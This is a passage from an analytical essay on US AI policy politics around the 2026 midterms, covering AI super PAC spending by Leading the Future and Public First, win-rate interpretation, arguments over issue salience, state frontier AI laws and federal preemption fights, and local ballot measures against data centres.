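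The share of Congress's AI posts that mentioned ethical issues rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Members of Congress must have got much of their interest in ethics from somewhere other than people posting with #AI. Those people are also a poor sample of the public, since anyone who used the hashtag in 2018 probably had a professional interest in the technology.

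Schiff warns that the results don't prove causation, because the same event could make both the public and Congress post more in the same week. The effect is also small in absolute terms, at one or two extra posts a week from all of Congress, and posting takes less effort than most things a politician can do.

### Stories and expert information

An experiment can avoid the problem of outside events because researchers decide who receives which message. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story about AI, some contained expert information, and the control emails only described the organisation. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked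 on links, signed up for a webinar or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Legislators' offices were as interested in ethics as in competition. Engagement was higher in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

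The result is encouraging for outsiders, since someone without technical knowledge can still tell a story. But every email came from a think tank, so the experiment only shows that a story gets attention when an organisation of some standing sends it. A nurse writing about her hospital's software might do better or worse. A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote.

The two studies suggest that legislators will read about the ethics of AI when someone contacts them directly, even if general online discussion doesn't clearly affect what they talk about. The comparison is loose, because one study covered Congress and the other state legislatures. If the pattern holds, organisations with the resources to contact every office have an advantage over a large but unorganised public.

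### Leading the Future and Public First

Campaign money can change a candidate's position without changing any voter's opinion of AI. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund and using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules and reward allies in both parties.

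Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would preempt state laws. It works through Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue ads without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

Public First launched a few months later to counter it, and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave money to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Sledge notes that Anthropic ruled out spending its donation on elections. The donation may still help fund campaigns indirectly, because a nonprofit that receives money for research and lobbying can spend more of its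 other donations on campaigns.

A few donors supplied half or more of the money on each side. Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave another $25 million. Together, these three households provided 60 per cent of the $125 million that Scripps News reports for the network. Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

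The advertisements this money paid for did not always mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that American Mission ran for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate in Texas. It called him a "MAGA warrior", and the closest it came to AI was his support for investing in technology to "defeat China". Gober won his primary, but his voters had not been asked to judge AI policy, and Gober himself was the person most likely to connect the money with AI.

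### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the state's frontier AI law. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Think Big spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

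The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost the primary, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side. But the winner was not an opponent of AI safety. Both leading candidates claimed to take AI's risks seriously, so the result doesn't show how Manhattan Democrats would have voted if the two had disagreed about AI.

The campaign may have been aimed at politicians elsewhere. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, thinks the network wanted to intimidate legislators out of supporting any AI regulation. Success would be very hard to measure, because the evidence would be bills that nobody introduced.

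The attack also caused problems for the people who funded it. According to Bloomberg's post-election report, carried by NDTV Profit, OpenAI employees objected strongly after the primary. Brockman then cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Bores's defeat also mobilised people who wanted stricter AI rules. Schattschneider's account of conflict would predict this kind of backlash, since bystanders learn from an expensive public attack that there is something to fight about.

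### How much the groups raised and spent

Published totals for the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars because they count different things. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million by April. HR NEWS reports that the main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) showed $50.3 million for 2025, and Axios reports another $25 million for the first quarter of 2026. Together, these come to $75.3 million, a little over half of the claimed total.

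The rest could be money in the affiliates or pledges that donors had not yet paid. Bloomberg describes the $140 million as "committed", and Brockman's cancelled donation shows that a donor can change his mind before paying. Announcing a large figure still helps the network, because it may frighten candidates even if the network never receives all the money.

Spending totals have a similar gap. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* cites TechCrunch's figure of $27.4 million for Leading the Future's spending on primaries. Stan cites WIRED's estimate of about $10 million for the group's spending on the general election.

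| What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future, all spending, according to Bloomberg | at least $54 million |
| Leading the Future, primaries plus general election, from TechCrunch and WIRED | about $37 million |
| Public First, all spending, by its own figures | more than $63 million |
| Both networks, primaries only, from FEC records | $50.7 million |
| All AI super PACs, House and Senate races, from the tracker Tech Influence Watch | $79 million |

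The first and third figures total $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker's total for all AI super PACs in congressional races. Part of the difference is the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida, and the $3 million Public First transferred to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress. Staff, research and advertisements about issues may account for much of the rest.

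The tracker's $79 million is the best starting point for a study of influence on Congress, because it covers money spent on identifiable federal races. Of the $50.7 million that Sledge found in the primaries, $21.3 million, or 42 per cent, was spent on Bores alone. A few races with such high spending can dominate any average.

### What the win rates measure

Bloomberg reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed won (85 per cent). Two of its races were still undecided, so the rate could have risen to 90 per cent. Public First won 10 of 17 (59 per cent). On their own, these figures might suggest that voters preferred candidates who wanted light regulation.

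But a group can raise its win rate by supporting people who would have won anyway. To measure influence, a researcher would have to estimate each candidate's chance of winning without the group's help, written pᵢ for candidate i, and subtract the sum of those chances from the actual number of wins, W:

extra wins = W − Σpᵢ

Suppose two groups back candidates without affecting any results. The first backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95 per cent chance of winning, and 8 in close races, each with a 45 per cent chance. It should expect 38 + 3.6 = 41.6 wins, a rate of 87 per cent. The second backs 5 safe candidates and 12 in close races, with the same chances. It should expect 4.75 + 5.4 = 10.15 wins, a rate of 60 per cent. These rates are close to those of the real groups.

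Even with good estimates of pᵢ, a small effect would be hard to find. In this example, chance alone would typically move each group's total by about two seats, so a group would need around four extra wins before chance became an unlikely explanation. Real races also tend to swing together, which makes the totals vary even more by chance.

Fairshake's record shows how much safe seats can raise a group's win rate. The group told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones (56 per cent). These figures are for cryptocurrency money, but Leading the Future followed the same model, and Bloomberg found that it also backed many candidates in safe seats.

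The AI networks mostly avoided close general election races. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to such races. He and the campaign finance observers he interviewed suggest that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. If so, public opinion had some effect before anyone voted, by making AI money a liability for candidates.

The largest exception was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024.

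*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping to produce Democratic victories. It probably helped in some races, and in the NBC exit poll 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Democrats did well across the country, and voters had many other reasons to want a change. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost. If opposition to light regulation had been the main cause of the Democratic victories, these Republicans should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. Public First backed too few Republicans to test this properly, but their losses suggest that party mattered more than AI policy.

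Winning candidates also don't always do what their backers want. Donalds supported state AI regulation after accepting Leading the Future's help. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Such cases suggest that campaign spending is an unreliable way to secure a vote for a particular bill. Access may still be worth paying for, because a company that wants no new law needs only enough sympathetic legislators to delay or weaken one.

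### Does rival company money let outsiders in?

On one reading, the contest between the networks shows a real split among the companies that outsiders can use. State legislators who write AI laws normally face a united industry, but in 2026 they could find a wealthy ally. Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of major AI laws in California and Colorado, and both will now be able to question developers in Congress. Money from part of the industry helped elect them, but they had worked on AI regulation before it arrived.

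The split may also have made it safer for other politicians to speak out. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now be more afraid of angry voters than of pro-AI spending. Some winners wanted more than either network did. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that William Lawrence, a Democrat from Michigan, built his campaign on opposing a local data centre and called for a pause in AI development.

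The other reading is that people who profit from AI paid for both sides of the debate. Bloomberg describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". The networks disagreed about how much oversight developers should have and whether states should provide it. Neither had an obvious reason to support a candidate who thought private companies should not build frontier models at all. If most of the money goes to candidates whose positions fall between those of Anthropic and OpenAI's president, candidates may come to see that range as the whole debate.

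The second reading explains the funding better, because a candidate who depends on Public First has a reason not to offend Anthropic. The first explains the election results better, because most of the Democrats who won after criticising technology companies did not depend on either network. The best evidence will come from issues on which Anthropic, OpenAI and their investors agree. For example, if they all wanted the antitrust protection that OpenAI has lobbied for, a researcher could check whether the members they supported voted for it more often than similar members they did not support.

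### The case for keeping AI out of politics

In *Seductive Salience*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht disputes that more public attention would help people who want stricter AI rules. He argues that once an AI issue becomes highly salient, ordinary party politics takes it over. Politicians connect it to whatever they already campaign on, such as inequality or child safety, and what happens to it then depends on voters' general mood. If unemployment rises for an unrelated reason, people will blame AI, and Congress may pass a law based on that blame.

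He accepts that salience is useful for some purposes. A large coalition can block a bad proposal without agreeing on anything else, as happened when artists, safety advocates and conservatives all opposed limits on state AI laws. Salience may also be necessary for large changes such as redistributing income to workers who lose their jobs. But he thinks that frontier safety needs precise rules and that a clumsy rule could be worse than none. He fears that heavy restrictions on releasing models would lead companies to use their best systems only internally, where the public would have less control over them.

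Leicht therefore wants industry and safety advocates to compromise before the public takes a strong interest. He suggests they could even coordinate their political spending to keep some subjects out of campaigns for a while. Leading the Future and Public First, which are now rivals, would then have the kind of arrangement critics already suspect.

He recognises that this is a problem for democracy, but argues that elected representatives may reasonably try to find a solution first and let the public judge their record afterwards. That works only if the public can tell what their representatives did. Voters could hardly judge an agreement if the people who made it had spent money to stop candidates from discussing it.

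Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First gives a more practical reply in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He argues that Congress will deal with AI anyway and that the organised groups that take part will determine what the law contains. If safety advocates stay away, he expects legislators to write it with companies and with campaigners who have other priorities. John Sherman, who runs a group that tries to explain extinction risk to the public, wants to start from worries about children and data centres, though extinction is his own main concern.

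Leicht worries that the popular causes in such a coalition will crowd out catastrophic risk. The midterms give this worry some support, since candidates talked much more about data centres, jobs and billionaires than about testing frontier models. Georgia's Democratic senator Jon Ossoff did mention extinction in his victory speech, but in a sentence about technology executives building bunkers, which is very close to the pattern Leicht describes.

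Leicht's alternative also has a weak record. From 2023 to 2025, AI was a much less prominent public issue and experts had good access to officials, yet Congress passed no general law on frontier safety. Leicht might reply that companies had little reason to compromise then, whereas now they can expect public anger. But then his plan depends on the movement he warns against, because companies will offer concessions to avoid a populist law only if they believe one could pass.

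The disagreement is partly about how likely a disaster is. Someone who thinks there are years to get frontier rules right has good reason to avoid a volatile public fight, but Leicht acknowledges that someone who expects a catastrophe soon may accept the risk of a badly written law.

### What Congress has done since November

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no frontier AI law in response to the election, and the new members do not take their seats until January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If every member votes, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override a Trump veto.

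The outgoing Congress has moved faster on the effects of AI that voters can see. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes measures to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, but the bill still needs a final vote. Senators introduced it in September, before the election, so the result can't have prompted it, though it may have won the bill some votes. Members of both parties are also trying to add stricter controls on chip exports to the annual defence bill, after a scandal at Nvidia drew attention to how the administration polices sales to China.

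The main frontier safety proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers developers above the same computing threshold as California's law. The original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on these developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would allow stricter state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

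This is the clearest movement on frontier policy since the vote, and a loss for companies that wanted one national standard. It isn't clear that concern about AI caused it. Trahan's party had just won the House, so she had less need to please Republicans, and she might have made the same change if food prices alone had won Democrats the House. Industry groups are still arguing for uniform rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the head of a technology trade association told a panel on 1 December that conflicting state laws would hurt small businesses most.

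House Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special AI panel. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their own authority. A special panel could develop expertise that Congress lacks, but it could shut out other legislators, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. That would be less likely if the panel could hold hearings and investigate companies while other committees kept their power to write laws.

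## How disputes move to states, local governments and other countries

Congress has passed no general law on frontier safety, so people who wanted one went to state legislatures. Technology companies that objected to the state laws then turned to Congress, the president, federal agencies and the courts. Political scientists call this venue shopping, or taking a dispute to the body most likely to decide it in one's favor. The losing side is usually the first to do it, as with conflict expansion.

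A venue also needs authority over the subject. Preemption depends on laws Congress passes, so a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. A federal agency can override the states only if Congress gave it that power. State legislatures can regulate companies that do business in their states. Towns have authority mostly over land use, so they can refuse a data centre but can't regulate the models that run in it.

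### Choosing a subsystem as well as a venue

Campaigners change venues when they take a complaint from a legislature to a court. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for staying in the legislature but presenting a bill as belonging to another policy area, such as presenting a policing bill as a bill about schools. In their study of state AI policy, they examine four possible triggers for legislators treating a new issue as a party matter: how advocates define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which subsystem handles the bill.

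The 129 state legislators in the survey came from 44 states, not including California or Texas, and answered in late 2021 and early 2022. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators.

| Legislators who said that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 |
| they preferred formal regulation to looser oversight | 67 | 38 |
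| the risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51 | 18 |
| the risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65 | 29 |
| the risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28 | 31 |

*Figures are percentages of each party's respondents.*

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 17 points between the parties. The differences over regulation, policing and weapons are too large to be explained by chance. The apparent agreement is less certain, because a six-point gap on ethical risks could reflect a true gap of 20 points.

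In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software used in deciding whether defendants should await trial in jail first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents disputed this, so the Republican sponsor argued for transparency instead and dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias. The bill then passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, was central to drafting the bill.

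In Illinois, Republican support for regulating AI in hiring depended on the policy tool. A 2019 law won support from both parties. It required employers to tell applicants when AI analysed their video interviews and to get their consent. When legislators proposed in 2021 that some employers should also report applicants' race, a group of Republicans voted against it, though the bill had no means of enforcement.

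Colorado passed two AI laws a year apart, the first on a party-line vote and the second with some Republican support. The first, in 2021, covered AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The second, in 2022, limited facial recognition in policing and schools. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it. Several of the Republicans who voted for it had opposed the insurance bill.

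Jacobson and colleagues think that academics and the link with schools helped the second bill. That is plausible, but the second bill also mainly restricted public bodies, whereas the first regulated a large private industry. With four cases, all of them bills that passed, nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The study is more convincing about the kind of rule that both parties accept. Duties to notify or disclose attracted wide support, but Jacobson and colleagues warn that this may be a "pseudo-consensus", with Democrats seeing disclosure as a first step and Republicans seeing it as a way to avoid anything stricter.

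### State frontier laws from 2024 to 2026

California's frontier laws moved towards disclosure in the same way. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued those that failed to comply. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and its sponsors included the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how people used them.

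That month Newsom asked the heads of three research institutions for advice. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which favoured published safety information, reports of harmful incidents, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. It did not cover jobs or the environmental effects of data centres because the working group understood Newsom's request to be mainly about frontier models.

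The report lists 24 people who reviewed its draft. Of these, 22 gave a university or research institute as their affiliation, and none gave a frontier developer. Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner, who had both testified at the Senate's AI hearings, were among the reviewers, so some of the same experts took part in both venues. The reviewers also included sceptics of catastrophic risk such as Arvind Narayanan, which suggests that the group was less narrow in its opinions than in its professional backgrounds.

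Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted much of this advice. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an outside audit. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote. OpenAI had asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, that December after negotiating a weaker version. The changes brought it closer to California's law and cut the largest fine for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version, but a super PAC network partly funded by OpenAI's president later spent millions of dollars opposing Bores.

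Illinois legislators had passed their own frontier safety bill, SB 315, by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That month, OpenAI called its plan to absorb the three state laws into a federal one "reverse federalism". Under such a plan, a company can accept a state's rule without wanting any state to have the power to write it.

Developers fought SB 1047 but accepted versions of the later bills, though the bills changed more than the developers' positions did. Wiener's supporters can reasonably reply that SB 53 became law and SB 1047 didn't. Developers now have legal duties they avoided in 2024, and New York and Illinois might never have acted without California's example.

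Two other California bills concern who would check developers' claims. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar arrangement. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a state register of AI auditors.

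The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier safety, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether these organisations were independent of the AI industry. This precaution is sensible because an organisation with few possible clients has a strong reason to please each of them.

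### The effort to return decisions to Washington

A company that prefers one national rule has a reason to seek federal action again whenever a state acts. Since 2025, supporters of preempting state laws have tried several federal venues.

| Date | Venue | Proposal | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Senators removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
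| November 2025 | House | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | President | Executive order against "onerous" state AI laws | In force, but cancels no state law |
| June 2026 | House | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | The sponsors replaced it with a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission | Policy statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
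| July 2026 | House | FRONTIER Act, covering three subjects | Trahan is rewriting it to protect stricter state laws |

After the Senate vote, House Republican leaders considered using the annual defence bill, as *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes. In an order the following month, Trump threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Republicans were divided, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said an executive order "can't block states", according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

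Several parts of the order, including the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws, had stalled by May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The Federal Trade Commission voted in July to seek comment on its statement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

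Federal pressure can work even where federal authority is doubtful. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it with a weaker, notice-based law before any court ruled. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia wrote a frontier safety bill that passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in that chamber (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Neither case proves that federal pressure was decisive, because legislators in both states may have had other doubts.

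The June proposal in the House, a 269-page draft by Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, was a more serious offer. It would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI systems, but not on how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors inspect them every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that she was persuaded in part by Anthropic's announcement of a model with striking hacking abilities.

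On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the freeze, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports. On preemption, the clearer division was between Washington and the states, although Jacobson and colleagues had found that AI was becoming a party issue. A Republican legislator in Utah, for example, has his own authority to protect, whatever he thinks of regulation.

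#### The argument against conflicting state rules

Supporters of preemption argue that companies which serve the whole country can't follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a panel on 1 December that some online safety laws require services to verify a user's age, while others restrict collecting the personal information needed to do it, Keith reports. Delay also makes preemption harder, because each new state law is one more that Congress would have to override.

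Schruers's example describes a real difficulty, but it has little to do with frontier models. Rules conflict only when a company can't obey them all. If one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a developer can obey both by reporting within 72 hours. The frontier laws are similar enough that OpenAI proposed combining them, so the argument that state laws conflict is weakest for these laws. It is stronger for a small business that has to check whether dozens of laws about hiring, chatbots or privacy apply to it.

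CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131.

#### A floor or a ceiling

Much now depends on whether federal law sets a ceiling or a floor for state rules. Suppose Congress requires incident reports within 72 hours, while one state requires them within 24 hours and another allows 15 days. A ceiling would make the deadline 72 hours everywhere. A floor would shorten the lenient state's deadline to 72 hours but leave the strict state's at 24. A developer with customers in every state might then report all incidents within 24 hours, so the strictest state would in effect set the national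 rule.

The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from setting stricter rules on the three subjects it covered. It would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or for a renewable 90 days after a full one. No other federal official could have restricted a model on those grounds. This would have given one office a great deal of power, though courts could have reviewed its orders.

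Trahan's November outline would replace the federal ceiling with a floor that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. At the start of December 2026, no federal statute preempted the state frontier laws. A bill with a floor would probably pass more easily in the new Democratic House, but Trump could still veto it.

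### Local opposition to data centres

The largest group of newcomers to AI politics, local voters deciding on data centres, has little connection with frontier AI policymaking. In 2026, American voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by 13 November, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a referendum on an ordinance that allowed up to $50 billion in bonds for a single project, whereas few people could get a hearing on frontier model testing with that many signatures.

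The people involved mostly want to protect their towns. Jessica Baker, an organiser with Conserve Ohio, told CNA that Democrats and Republicans both supported bans, and that residents worried about electricity, water and their children's health (*AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box*, 2026). The measures described in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) address these concerns by restricting data centres, and none regulates an AI model. Many limit electrical power to 25 megawatts, and others restrict a building's size or require public approval.

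State governments have been slower to act. Maine's legislature voted in April to stop permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). At least 21 Maine municipalities had adopted similar restrictions of their own. After the midterms, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause until June 2027 (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026).

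This opposition might still affect frontier policy by making computing power scarce. If enough towns refused the data centres that developers need to train larger models, training would slow down without any law on AI. That had not happened by the middle of 2026, when American data centre capacity under construction was 48 per cent higher than six months earlier, though this figure predates the November votes. But companies can also venue-shop, since one that loses in one town has thousands of others to try.

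Local limits could also strengthen the largest companies. The National Law Review article, which advises developers and investors, notes that when new data centres are harder to build, existing ones face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents. A frontier developer that already owns its computing capacity would gain an advantage over a start-up that has to rent it.

For now, data-centre politics is better described as a separate subsystem that overlaps with frontier policy at elections. It has its own venues (town councils, zoning boards and utility regulators) and its own experts. The White House's March framework would have kept the two apart. It would have barred states from regulating AI development but let local authorities keep control over where data centres go, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI* (2026).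 Supporters of preemption give up very little with that concession, since a town that can refuse a building still has no influence over what companies do with models elsewhere.

The separation between local disputes and frontier AI policy may not last. A candidate who wins an election by opposing a data centre can vote on model testing once in Congress, and may draw in voters who distrust AI companies for local reasons. Those voters would put pressure on frontier AI policymakers, but wouldn't necessarily have a view on how to test models.

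### Who takes part in the new venues

Congressional investigations could force companies to disclose more than they would choose to. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic committee leaders have promised inquiries into AI companies, data centres and the White House's links with industry, and that Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee with subpoena power can demand internal documents that a state legislator or a journalist would struggle to get. But it can't set a safety standard by itself, and the companies adapt quickly. Nvidia began looking for Democratic lobbyists before its chief executive's December testimony on a chip export scandal.

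More than two dozen House members have joined a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to assess incidents through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. This would inform more legislators, although the contacts would mostly be people already in the subsystem.

The European Union's new powers over developers are much stronger. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal from the European market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also gives some outsiders a formal role. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about its developer. Meta refused to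 sign the voluntary code of practice but must still follow these rules. Enforcement will depend, however, on evidence that the developers largely hold.

The new venues differ in how many outsiders they admit and how much authority they have over frontier models.

| Venue | Who is new | Authority over frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| State legislatures | State legislators from both parties | Binding rules, unless Congress overrides them |
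| Local ballots and councils | Large numbers of residents | None |
| Congressional investigations | Committee leaders with little previous part in frontier policy | Can compel evidence but not set rules |
| European Commission | Independent scientists and businesses that use the models | Binding rules and fines within the EU |

The venue with by far the most newcomers has no authority over models. State legislatures come closest to having both newcomers and authority. They have reduced concentration in one important sense, because a company that persuades the White House now also has to persuade Sacramento and Albany. They have done less to reduce insularity, because some of the same people advise in several places, though their advice may be good. For example, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, was one of the reviewers of California's expert report, and AVERI, the auditing institute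 he later founded, praised the FRONTIER Act's auditing provisions and narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so other legislatures may soon take up frontier bills. If they copy California's text, developers will answer to more governments under much the same rules. It would be a better sign of openness if a state law still contained a requirement from outside the existing group of developers, safety organisations and academic advisers after the governor had negotiated with the companies.
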